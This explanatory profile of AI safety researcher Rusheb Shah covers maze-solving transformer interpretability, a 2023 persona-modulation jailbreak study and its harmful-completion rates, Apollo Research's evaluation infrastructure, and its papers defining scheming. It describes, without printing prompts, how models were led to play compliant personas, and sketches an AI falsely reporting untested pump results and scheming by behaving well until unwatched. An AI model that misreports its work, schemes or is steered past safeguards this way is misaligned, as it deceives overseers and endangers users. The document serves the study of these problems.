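# Rusheb Shah: Career and Research in AI Safety

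## Shah's career in outline and the 2023 research on maze-solving models

Rusheb Shah is a software engineer and researcher in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They work at Apollo Research, a company that tests such systems for scheming, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend while hiding their real aims or abilities.

Shah's published research starts in 2023. That spring they worked with a team on small neural networks that solve mazes, which led to two papers, in September and December. Shah was also first author that year of a study of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. ML Anthology's bibliography page, *Shah, Rusheb*, lists the jailbreak study and the second maze paper as workshop papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Shah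 later joined Apollo Research. An undated Apollo job notice, *Evals Software Engineer*, lists them on the evaluations team, and in November 2026 the company's *About Apollo* page listed them as a Member of Technical Staff under "Infrastructure & Security". That page has no biography of Shah, and their education and employment before 2023 appear to be undocumented.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (in ordinary text, words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It then adds its prediction to the sequence and predicts again. To make each prediction, it turns every token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise in turn.

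Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are right, but nobody writes down the method the network uses, so researchers have to try to recover it from the numbers.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model a task, record what it does and grade the results. The maze papers are mainly interpretability research but include some evaluation.

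### A project at AI Safety Camp

The maze research came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts people who mostly have not worked together into small online teams. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, the call for applicants, offered a project, "Understanding Search in Transformers", under Michael Ivanitskiy of the Colorado School of Mines. The cohort ran from March to June 2023, according to *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, a team member's summary. In *April 2023* (2023), the Long-Term Future Fund recorded a grant of $72,500 for participants' stipends. Shah was one of nine people on the maze team. The organisers told applicants that not every project required experience in AI safety, mathematics or machine learning, so membership does not show what Shah had done before.

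The "search" in the project's name is the process of comparing possible sequences of actions and picking one that reaches a goal. On the project's page, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy wrote that the aim was to find such a process inside a transformer, understand it and re-target it, or direct it towards a different goal. Doing so would let researchers inspect and correct the goal a planning system is pursuing. On a poster about the project, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues argued that small models are easier to analyse, that people can see a maze's structure at a glance, and that solving mazes is a good test of whether a model can plan. The team did not reach the re-targeting stage. Its two papers present a tool for making mazes and evidence that some transformers build an internal map of them, but do not identify a search procedure.

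### From a maze to a line of text

The maze research began with a Python package called maze-dataset, which Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023). They wrote that earlier maze generators gave researchers too little control over how mazes were generated and produced them only as images, which cannot be used to train a text model. The team wanted this control so that they could train a model on one kind of maze and test it on a slightly different kind, to see which of its behaviors persisted.

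A three-by-three maze is enough to follow the package's steps. Label each square by row and column, starting from (0,0) at the top left. The usual generating method, randomised depth-first search, starts on one square and keeps moving to a random neighbour it has not yet visited, opening a passage each time. When it has nowhere new to go, it backs up to the last square that still has an unvisited neighbour. Suppose it goes from (0,0) to (1,0), (1,1), (2,1) and (2,0), gets stuck there, backs up to (2,1), and continues through (2,2), (1,2), (0,2) and (0,1). It has now visited all nine squares and opened eight passages:

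```
(0,0)   (0,1)───(0,2)
  │               │
(1,0)───(1,1)   (1,2)
          │       │
(2,0)───(2,1)───(2,2)
```

The package stores this as a boolean array, a block of ones and zeros. One layer of the array records for each square whether a passage leads down from it, and the other whether a passage leads right:

```
down     right
1 0 1    0 1 0
0 1 1    1 0 0
0 0 0    1 1 0
```

The middle entry of the "down" layer is 1 because a passage runs from (1,1) to (2,1). The middle entry of the "right" layer is 0 because a wall stands between (1,1) and (1,2). Passages up and to the left need no entries because each is already recorded as another square's passage down or right. The two layers therefore have 18 entries in total, while a full table of connections between squares would have 81.

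Next the package picks two squares at random and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The path from (0,0) to (1,2) is (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (1,2). Depth-first mazes contain no loops, so this is the only route that does not double back. The package can also add random extra passages, which create loops, so two paths may tie for shortest. A* settles ties arbitrarily, which affects how to interpret some of the scores below.

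Finally, the package writes the maze as text. It lists the eight passages in random order, in the form "(2,1) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (0,2)", between two markers. The origin, the target and the path follow, each between its own markers. Every square is a single token, and walls are shown only by the passages missing from the list. The tokens don't encode that (0,0) is closer to (0,1) than to (2,2), so a transformer that solves mazes has to learn the geometry from examples.

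Shah is listed second among the paper's eleven authors. The last two are faculty co-authors, and the five before them are in reverse alphabetical order. This suggests that the first four are ordered by how much each person did, though the paper has no statement of contributions. In the acknowledgements, Ivanitskiy and colleagues thanked AI Safety Camp and AI Safety Support for "bringing many of the authors together".

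The package remained in use after the project ended. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test general-purpose language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes presented as a list of passages but only 34% of those presented as a grid of characters. Li and colleagues concluded that such models lack a robust internal picture of space. However, their mazes had loops and they counted only exact matches with the stored solution, so some answers marked wrong may have been equally short paths.

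### How well the models solved mazes

In the second paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers on the package's output and concentrated on two models. The smaller has about 1.2 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and trained only on "forkless" mazes, corridors in which no square has more than two passages. The larger has about 9.6 million parameters and trained on mazes with many forks. (The appendix swaps these two counts, but the number and width of the layers fit the main text.) At test time, each model received everything up to the marker that opens the path, then generated squares until it produced the closing marker, with no rule to stop it from generating a path through a wall.

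The team scored both models on six-by-six mazes they had not seen in training:

| Type of maze | Model | Exactly correct path | No walls crossed | Target reached | First step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | Smaller | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Forkless | Larger | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Depth-first | Smaller | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 67.2% |
| Depth-first | Larger | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 86.7% |
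| Depth-first with loops | Smaller | 24.2% | 49.6% | 92.6% | 66.4% |
| Depth-first with loops | Larger | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

On depth-first mazes, the larger model gave exactly correct paths 82.4% of the time and the smaller model 24.2%. This gap can't be attributed to size, because the smaller model had no forks in its training mazes and learned from the whole sequence, while the larger learned only from the path. The "target reached" figures are more informative, because the smaller model ended on the target in 94.5% of depth-first mazes but avoided walls in only 37.5%. In the three-by-three example, that is like writing (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), which reaches the target by going through the wall beside it.

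The larger model was also less accurate on seven-by-seven depth-first mazes, where the share of its paths that were exactly correct fell to 29.3%, though it still reached the target 98.4% of the time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues noted that its training mazes had been dense only within six-by-six areas. They described the exact-correctness scores for the loop mazes as lower bounds because of ties between paths.

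### Looking for a map inside

To find out whether the larger model held a map of the maze, the team used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a fact can be read off a network's internal activations. They took the list of numbers that the model computes at one particular token, the marker that opens the path. By that point the model has read the whole maze but has not yet written any of the solution. For every layer of the model, every square and each of the four directions, they trained a separate probe to satisfy

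```
R_l(t) · p_l(x, y, dir) > 0.5   exactly when   wall(x, y, dir) is true
```

Here R_l(t) is the model's list of numbers at layer l and token t, and p_l(x, y, dir) is the probe, a list of the same length. The two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up, and a total above 0.5 means a wall. In the small maze, the total should be above 0.5 for the probe for (1,1) facing right and below 0.5 for the one facing down. A six-by-six maze needs 144 such probes at each layer.

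The probes worked best at the second layer of the larger model, where the team could redraw whole mazes from that single token with few errors. Part of this accuracy is due to the outer walls, which are the same in every maze and account for 24 of the 144 answers in a six-by-six grid. Probes at later layers did worse. In the smaller model the team found no clear map of this sort. They also trained a range of other transformers, and some solved mazes well without any map that a linear probe could recover, although the very best models did have one. A readable map is therefore associated with high performance but does not seem to be necessary for it.

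A different method pointed to what the paper calls "adjacency heads". An attention head is a component that lets a transformer, while working on one token, draw information from earlier ones. The team estimated how much each head in the smaller model pushed the output towards the correct next token:

```
C(l,h) = average of  LayerNorm(R_l,h) · (E(c) − r(c))
```

R_l,h is what head h at layer l adds to the computation, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. E(c) is the model's internal code for the correct token c, and r(c) is the average code of all the other tokens. A high score means the head's output points towards the code for the correct token and away from the average of the others. The team then examined which inputs the high-scoring heads used. One head in layer 5 put most of its weight on squares exactly one step along a passage from the current position, so its weighting depended on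 where the walls were in that maze. Neighbouring squares had similar codes after training, but those codes are the same for every maze, so they cannot reflect the walls of a particular one.

The map and the adjacency head were found in different models, which weakens the case that a transformer first builds a map and its heads then use it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues saw an indirect sign of this in the larger model, where squares reachable from the current one became more probable after the second layer, but they did not trace the change to particular heads.

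The team also acknowledged that all of this evidence is correlational, since a probe can recover information that a network holds but never uses. Their closest evidence of use was that, during training, the map became clearer in the same periods in which the larger model's performance rose fastest. They called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role, and left interventions on the network to future work.

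Shah's contribution to these findings is hard to determine. The paper marks three of its twelve authors as primary contributors (Ivanitskiy, Alex Spies and Tilman Räuker), and Shah is not among them. Shah is listed eighth, which indicates little about how much they contributed, since the six names after the primary contributors are in alphabetical order.

### Later tests of cause

Those three later worked on a follow-up without Shah. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two new models of about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Instead of probes, they used sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that rewrite a model's list of numbers as a longer list, mostly zeros. The hope is that each nonzero entry represents one recognisable thing. The entries they found represented individual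 passages in the maze.

They could then edit the map. When they switched on the entry for a passage that did not exist, the model often wrote a path through it. In the small maze, switching on the passage between (1,1) and (1,2) should produce the short route through the wall, and this time the route would be correct according to the model's altered map. Adding passages worked better than deleting them. Every deletion failed in one of the two models, but for the unrelated reason that the test mazes had more passages than that model could handle.

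In the follow-up, Spies and colleagues also offer a reason why earlier attempts to change a model's behaviour along directions found by linear probes had failed. In the model that tracked word order the same way as the models in those attempts, each passage depended on two entries, one specific to that passage and one shared by all passages. Pushing along a single probe direction would disturb both. The follow-up's interventions show that some maze-solving transformers use their maps. Nobody has reported a successful edit of the 2023 models, so it is still unknown whether they used theirs.

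## The 2023 jailbreak study and Shah's comments on it

For the maze papers, Shah's team trained small models and examined their internals. Shah's other 2023 project tested how easily a user could jailbreak large chatbots, without studying how the chatbots worked internally.

Shah is first author of the resulting preprint, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), written with Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, Soroush Pour, Arush Tagade, Stephen Casper and Javier Rando. "Black-box" means that an attacker only needs to send the model text and read its replies, as an ordinary user can. The preprint lists an institution for each of the five co-authors but none for Shah, so it doesn't show where Shah was working at the time.

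The NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling lists the paper under an earlier title, *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation*, and omits Casper. ML Anthology's record of the workshop paper has the later title but also omits Casper, which suggests that Casper joined after the team had submitted the workshop version.

The team got models to answer requests they would normally refuse by having them play characters who would comply. The team called this kind of jailbreak persona modulation and used another language model to automate it.

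Pour, Shah and three of their co-authors (2023) announced the preprint on 7 November 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In a footnote, they credited co-author Feuillade-Montixi with developing the "model psychology and prompt engineering techniques" behind persona modulation, and described the team's own contribution as automating and scaling them. The preprint lists Shah first, and its authors are not in alphabetical order, which suggests that Shah had a leading role in that work, though it doesn't show which pieces Shah did.

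In the same post, the team wrote that they wanted to show models like GPT-4 and Claude 2 were not robust to misuse, despite their developers' efforts. They concluded that the usual way of training chatbots was inadequate. In this training, a model learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and then receives rewards for the kinds of answers people prefer. The conclusion is broader than the experiments can support, because a successful attack shows only that a particular model had a weakness at the time, and better training of the same kind might still remove it.

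### What the rates measured

The study's main result is each model's harmful completion rate, the share of its answers graded as harmful. Persona modulation raised the rate from 0.23% to 42.5% in GPT-4, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The same persona-modulation prompts produced rates of 61.0% in Claude 2, which ran Anthropic's chatbot, and 35.9% in Vicuna, an open-source chatbot.

The team described the change in GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase. The arithmetic is right, but the multiple is so large because the starting rate was tiny, so the final rate of 42.5% is more useful. If GPT-4 had given harmful answers 1% of the time to begin with, the same final rate would have been about a 42-fold increase.

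In the workshop abstract, Shah and colleagues called the prompts "fully transferable" to Claude 2 and Vicuna. The preprint's abstract omits "fully" and gives the success rates, which show that the prompts worked better on Claude 2 than on GPT-4 and somewhat worse on Vicuna. These rates don't show how the three models rank on safety, because an attack designed for Claude 2 or Vicuna might have produced different results.

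A harmful completion rate measures how often a model complies. It doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, whether a person could act on it, or whether it adds anything to what that person could find online. A commenter on the forum post raised this with the team, pointing out that most categories in the study's chart involved promoting or encouraging something bad, and that the web already has plenty of such material. For the few categories that involved dangerous instructions, the commenter asked whether anyone with expertise had checked the answers for accuracy, and whether the team had compared them with what the same effort would turn up in a web search. In similar tests, the commenter had found small open-source models clearly less useful than Wikipedia, but acknowledged that GPT-4 was far larger and could hold much more information.

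Without such checks, 42.5% is not the probability that GPT-4 would have given a criminal real help. But the figure may also understate the problem, because a determined user can try again after a refusal. Shah and colleagues reported that their method could produce 15 attacks in 10 minutes for less than $2.

The team notified the companies whose models they had attacked, withheld the prompts and the full details of the attack, and invited other safety researchers to get in touch. Withholding the prompts made the study harder to misuse, but it also made it harder for outsiders to repeat the experiment and check the rates.

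### What Shah said about the results

In Scientific American's *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, Shah said that "in the current state of things" the study's attacks "mainly show" that people can get models to say things their developers don't want them to say. This claim is more modest than the forum post's warning of "societal harm", and it stays within what a compliance rate can establish. Shah added that as models become more powerful, "maybe the potential for these attacks to become dangerous grows."

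Shah also said that reducing the weakness to zero was "probably unrealistic", but thought it important to ask, "How close to zero can we get?" Pour, who founded the AI safety company Harmony Intelligence, told the magazine that taking on personas is "a very core thing that these models do". Such a central ability is hard to train away, even when people can abuse it.

According to Scientific American, the researchers estimated that using one AI to attack another could speed up the search for jailbreaks by a factor of 25. Speed matters because developers fix jailbreaks as they become public, so attackers need new ones. OpenAI declined to comment on the study, and neither Anthropic nor the Vicuna team had responded by the time of publication. Mike Katell, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved, said that developers were working hard on safety but that competition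 might outweigh that work. He expected at least a few developers to tire of the effort.

### Whether safeguards have come close to zero

The 2023 rates are for models that developers have long since replaced. The broadest official evidence on newer models is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published on 18 December 2025. The institute, a government body, had by then studied more than 30 leading AI systems. It had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

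However, finding one had become much harder in some cases. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and more than 7 hours for the other, roughly 40 times as long. The institute attributed such progress to extra layers of protection, including faster repair of known weaknesses, separate systems that monitor conversations, and deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts.

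Those hours are not comparable with the 2023 percentages. Once the experts had a working attack on the better-defended system, it performed about as well as the attack on the weaker one. A harmful completion rate measured at that point would have shown little improvement, even though most people would have given up long before then. The answer to Shah's question therefore depends partly on the measure. By 2025 the best safeguards had greatly increased the effort an attacker needed, but had not stopped an expert willing to spend a day on an attack.

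Progress was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open models like Vicuna are even harder to protect because users run their own copies. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't repair those copies.

The UK AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

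The nonprofit FAR.AI found a similar divide in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They found one for under $300 in both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000. They cautioned that they had not tried every kind of attack and that a skilled attacker would probably do better. The gap between developers is close to what Katell had expected in 2023.

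Specialists have continued to break even strong safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the institute's testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

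Claude Fable 5 shows how disruptive fixing even a limited failure can be. Before its release on 9 June 2026, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards to get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

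Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and replies. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming work more often. On jailbreaks in general, Anthropic nearly agreed with Shah, writing that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

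### Whether the attacks have become more dangerous

Shah also predicted that jailbreaks might become more dangerous as models improved, and the evidence since then supports this. The UK AI Security Institute found that the jailbreaks it discovered produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The underlying models also contain much more knowledge. By late 2025, the best of them scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended science questions.

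The institute also ran the kind of comparison the forum commenter had asked for, in which non-experts wrote plans for a difficult virology procedure, some with the help of a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The comparison did not test jailbreaks, and it assessed written plans rather than completed experiments. It does indicate that a model can now provide help beyond that of a web search, which nobody had established for the answers in the 2023 study.

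Anthropic's decisions about its own products support the same conclusion. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public abilities that Anthropic had judged too risky to release.

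Still, a more powerful model does not make every jailbreak dangerous, as the Amazon case showed. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this into account. One criterion is "capability gain", or how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak with no gain gets the lowest rating, however reliably the model complies. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same output today would score zero, because every standard scanner detects the flaw. This view refines Shah's point about power, because it ties the danger to how far a model is ahead of what everyone else can already use.

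By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers can make the risks of AI very small but can never reduce them "to precisely zero".

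## Software engineering and infrastructure at Apollo Research

After the jailbreak study, which was about people misusing a model, Shah joined Apollo Research. Apollo concentrates on harm that comes from the model itself, above all scheming.

Apollo Research, a London organisation, announced its launch in May 2023. It planned to build tests for deception in AI models and to audit the leading companies' models as an outside auditor. Shah was not among its eight initial members, led by chief executive Marius Hobbhahn. At first, the nonprofit Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose.

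Shah probably joined Apollo Research between September 2023 and late 2024, though no public source gives the date. In a mid-2023 hiring post, Apollo said that Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led its evaluations work and that it planned to make two to four more offers in that area, with start dates between September and November. Shah may have received one of these offers. The November 2023 jailbreak preprint lists no affiliation for Shah, which hints at a later start, but they could have done that work before taking the job. The late 2024 limit is based on two papers. Shah's bibliography page on dblp, *Rusheb Shah*, lists Shah and several Apollo staff as authors of a 2024 paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Shah was also an author of Apollo's December 2024 paper on scheming.

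Apollo was small at the time. It reported growing from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024) and making five more hires by December 2024 (Apollo Research, *18-month update*, 2024).

### Shah's roles in 2025 and 2026

The first clear description of Shah's job is in *Evals Software Engineer*, a job advertisement with an application deadline of 23 May 2025. Apollo told applicants that they would work closely with Shah and Andrei Matveiakin, "the full-time software engineers on the evals team". The evals (evaluations) team had eight members. Apollo also named both engineers in *Evals Software Engineer (Infrastructure focus)*, an advertisement with a June deadline. That job was to lead work on infrastructure, the cloud computers, access controls and job-running systems that the evaluations depend on.

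By December 2025 the pair had become a software team of four. Apollo Research's *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2025) lists Shah, Matveiakin, Alex Kedryk and Glen Rodgers. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025), posted two weeks earlier, lists all four in the eleven-person evals team, so the software team was probably part of it.

During 2026 Shah's work moved towards security. Early that year, Apollo Research described the same four people in *Security Operations Engineer* as handling "infrastructure and secure software development". By about March, when it was looking for its first dedicated security employee, it described Shah and Rodgers in *Senior Security Engineer* as the infrastructure team. In late August it wrote in *Security Engineer* that Shah led the "Infra and Security team", whose other members were Rodgers and Steven Lee.

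The 2026 notices are available only as copies on job boards, so their dates are approximate. One copy from mid-2026 still lists Shah in a four-person research software team, which suggests that the teams overlapped for a while. Shah's entry on Apollo's staff page in November 2026 supports the general direction, though the job title there is little guide to seniority because Apollo gives it to nearly all its technical employees.

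### How an evaluation runs

Apollo Research tests unreleased models in what it calls evaluation campaigns. In November 2025, it reported running one about every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of test environments.

As an example of a single test run, suppose researchers want to know whether a model will report work it has not done. They write a scenario in which the model is an assistant at a pump factory and has to pressure-test ten pumps and send the results to a manager. It has one tool to test a pump and another to send the report.

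The evaluation software creates a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can act without affecting real systems, and sends the model the scenario. The model replies with a request to test the first pump. The software runs the tool and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop continues until the model sends its report or reaches a limit on time or text.

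During the run, the software saves each message, tool request and output in a transcript. A scorer then grades the run. Some tests need another language model as the scorer, but here a short program can count the pressure tests in the transcript and compare them with the results in the report. If the model reported on ten pumps after testing seven, the program marks the report as false. The software stores the grade with the transcript and settings, and after many runs it calculates the share of false reports.

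In a real campaign, Apollo's staff then use language models to search the transcripts for the most revealing behaviour. They run follow-up experiments on what they find, send the best evidence to the developer and answer its questions.

### How a software fault can change the result

Suppose the pump test runs 200 times, and in 50 of those runs a pressure test takes too long and times out. The software should return an error message and let the model continue. Because of a fault, it ends the whole run instead. No report exists for those 50 runs, so the scorer finds nothing false in them. With these invented numbers, the results would be:

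| Kind of run | Runs | False reports with working software | False reports with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pressure test finishes | 150 | 6 | 6 |
| A pressure test times out | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| All runs | 200 | 36 (18%) | 6 (3%) |

The fault reduces the reported rate from 18% to 3%, although the model hasn't changed. Leaving out the unfinished runs would barely help, because 6 false reports in 150 runs is still only 4%. The missing runs are the ones in which the model was most likely to make up a result, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample.

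If the fault appeared between tests of an old model and a new one, the new model would look far more honest. A drop that large would at least make people suspicious, because with 200 runs and a true rate of 18%, chance alone would usually produce a figure between about 13% and 23%. But if the fault ended only 10 of the 50 runs and removed 6 false reports, the rate would be 15%, and nobody could distinguish that from ordinary variation from the percentage alone.

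The 31 October 2026 entry in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists two fixes to Inspect, the evaluation framework that Apollo uses. Before these fixes, a limit reached by one tool or agent ended the entire test sample in certain set-ups.

### What the engineers build

The projects Apollo listed in spring 2025 included several defences against such errors. One was a searchable database of all past runs. In the pump example, researchers could use it to see that runs had suddenly become shorter or that more of them lacked a report. Another was a set of tools for reading transcripts, with which a researcher would see that the run stopped straight after the time-out.

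Apollo also wanted faster and more reliable automated checks on its code. For example, a check could replace the model with a script that always hits a time-out and then sends a false report. If the scorer failed to mark the report as false, the engineers would find the fault before any real test. Apollo specifically wanted to remove "flaky" checks, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code. People learn to ignore a check that often fails for no reason, and may then ignore a real failure.

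Other projects were mainly about speed and consistency. A job-running tool would let researchers start tests on remote machines, and shared conventions would help them build new kinds of tests consistently. By December, Apollo Research also wanted automated pipelines to shorten the time between getting access to a new model and reporting the main results. Another project would route all the traffic of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence) through a service so that software could spot undesirable behaviour in real time.

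Apollo listed these as work for the team and did not record who built what. In a hiring post at the end of 2025, Apollo wrote that internal tools and infrastructure had "dramatically accelerated our evaluation work", and acknowledged that the engineering jobs were less public-facing than the research ones. Apollo had reason to praise jobs it was trying to fill, but the UK AI Security Institute described the work similarly in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, writing that much of the infrastructure behind evaluations is "invisible, rarely documented" and that each team builds it from scratch. This helps explain why there is so little public record of Shah's main work at Apollo.

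### The move to Inspect

The institute released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Apollo already had its own evaluation framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples. After trying Inspect for three months, Apollo announced in November 2024 that it would use Inspect to build all new tests (Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*).

One reason was that Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. It also expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. And it was impressed by Inspect's developers, who often added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

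Switching to Inspect meant that Apollo had less control and would generally wait longer for new features. Converting old tests would take perhaps weeks of work and involve finding new bugs. Apollo also lost some protection against mistakes, because Inspect did not give the same high priority as Apollo's own framework to type safety, which means checking that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects. Apollo was discussing improvements with the Inspect team when it announced the switch.

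A bug in Inspect can affect every group that uses the framework, but shared use also means more people can notice the bug. According to UK AISI, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and METR, another organisation that tests advanced models, has built its own evaluation platform on top of it.

Shah appears to be one of the contributors. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics from about September 2025, lists 18 pull requests (proposed code changes) from an account named "rusheb", almost certainly Shah's, the eleventh-highest total among 155 accounts. It also lists 11 issues, which are bug reports or requests, from that account. These totals don't show what the changes did or how many the maintainers accepted, but they are more direct evidence of Shah's own engineering than a team's project list. Shah had also added support for BERT, an older Google language model, to TransformerLens,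 an open-source interpretability library.

### Apollo's changes in 2026

When it was founded, Apollo considered becoming a public benefit corporation but was wary of the incentives of selling audits or tools. It wrote that philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all of its work. By January 2026 it had concluded that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and tests. Apollo Research (2026) announced an investment round led by the venture capital firm 50Y and a separate product team, which would start with tools for monitoring AI agents.

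Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" to protect its purpose. This director is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who previously worked at OpenAI. Apollo plans to add a second mission director if the board grows to six. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the seats, so they could not outvote the other directors on their own.

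Apollo also shifted its research agenda from evaluations for scheming to the "Science of Scheming", according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It wanted to find out whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It argued that testing today's models can't show what the next generation will do, so researchers need to study how behaviour changes as developers scale up training, for example by rewarding models for success on longer tasks.

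Evaluations became the second priority, but Apollo still called its campaigns central to the agenda. Researchers need to observe many models to distinguish a general pattern from one model's quirk, so the new agenda still depends on software that can run many tests and keep the results comparable over time.

Apollo has also sought closer access to the companies it works with. In September 2026 it argued that outsiders who test only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development, and that they need the same access as employees (Apollo Research's *Our blog*). That November it published an account of a four-month pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI across training, evaluations and internal deployment.

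Closer access means that a security failure at Apollo Research could do more damage to its partners. In the August notice that named Shah as team lead, Apollo wrote that security exists to protect the trust of the AI companies the company works with and to make its research possible. Its staff were putting around 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents, which made the company "both a target and a testbed". Apollo described the problem as a new form of insider risk because an agent with access to code and passwords can cause the same kind of harm as a careless or hostile employee.

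The team planned to move gradually to "zero trust", an approach in which systems verify every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This would limit the damage if an attacker stole a password or an AI agent misbehaved. The team also planned to use AI agents to investigate security alerts, so that monitoring could keep up with Apollo's growing use of agents. Another project was to strengthen the sandboxes in which Apollo runs its tests, while slowing researchers down as little as possible.

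## The Apollo papers on scheming that Shah coauthored

Alongside their engineering work, Shah coauthored three Apollo papers on scheming between November 2024 and September 2025. The papers cover how a developer could argue that its system is safe from scheming, whether 2024 models would scheme in tests, and whether training can stop this behaviour.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defined scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". Misaligned goals are ones the developers did not intend, and "strategically" means that the system plans over several steps, for example by behaving well until nobody is watching. A model that makes up missing pump results has deceived its manager, but it isn't scheming if its only goal was to finish the task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*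 (2025), this kind of simple deception was the most common failure in models in use at the time.

Earlier writers had used "scheming" for a strategy that a model follows during training. Balesni and colleagues also included models that start scheming while in use, because most of the same precautions apply.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Apollo wrote its sketch of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, with researchers from several other organisations, including the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The sketch splits the risk into three factors:

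```
P(unacceptable outcome from scheming)
    =  P(the system can scheme)
    ×  P(it will scheme, if it can)
    ×  P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)
```

A developer can show that the product is small by showing that any one factor is small. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk is 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues thought real estimates would very likely be inaccurate, so they used the formula mainly to organise the arguments.

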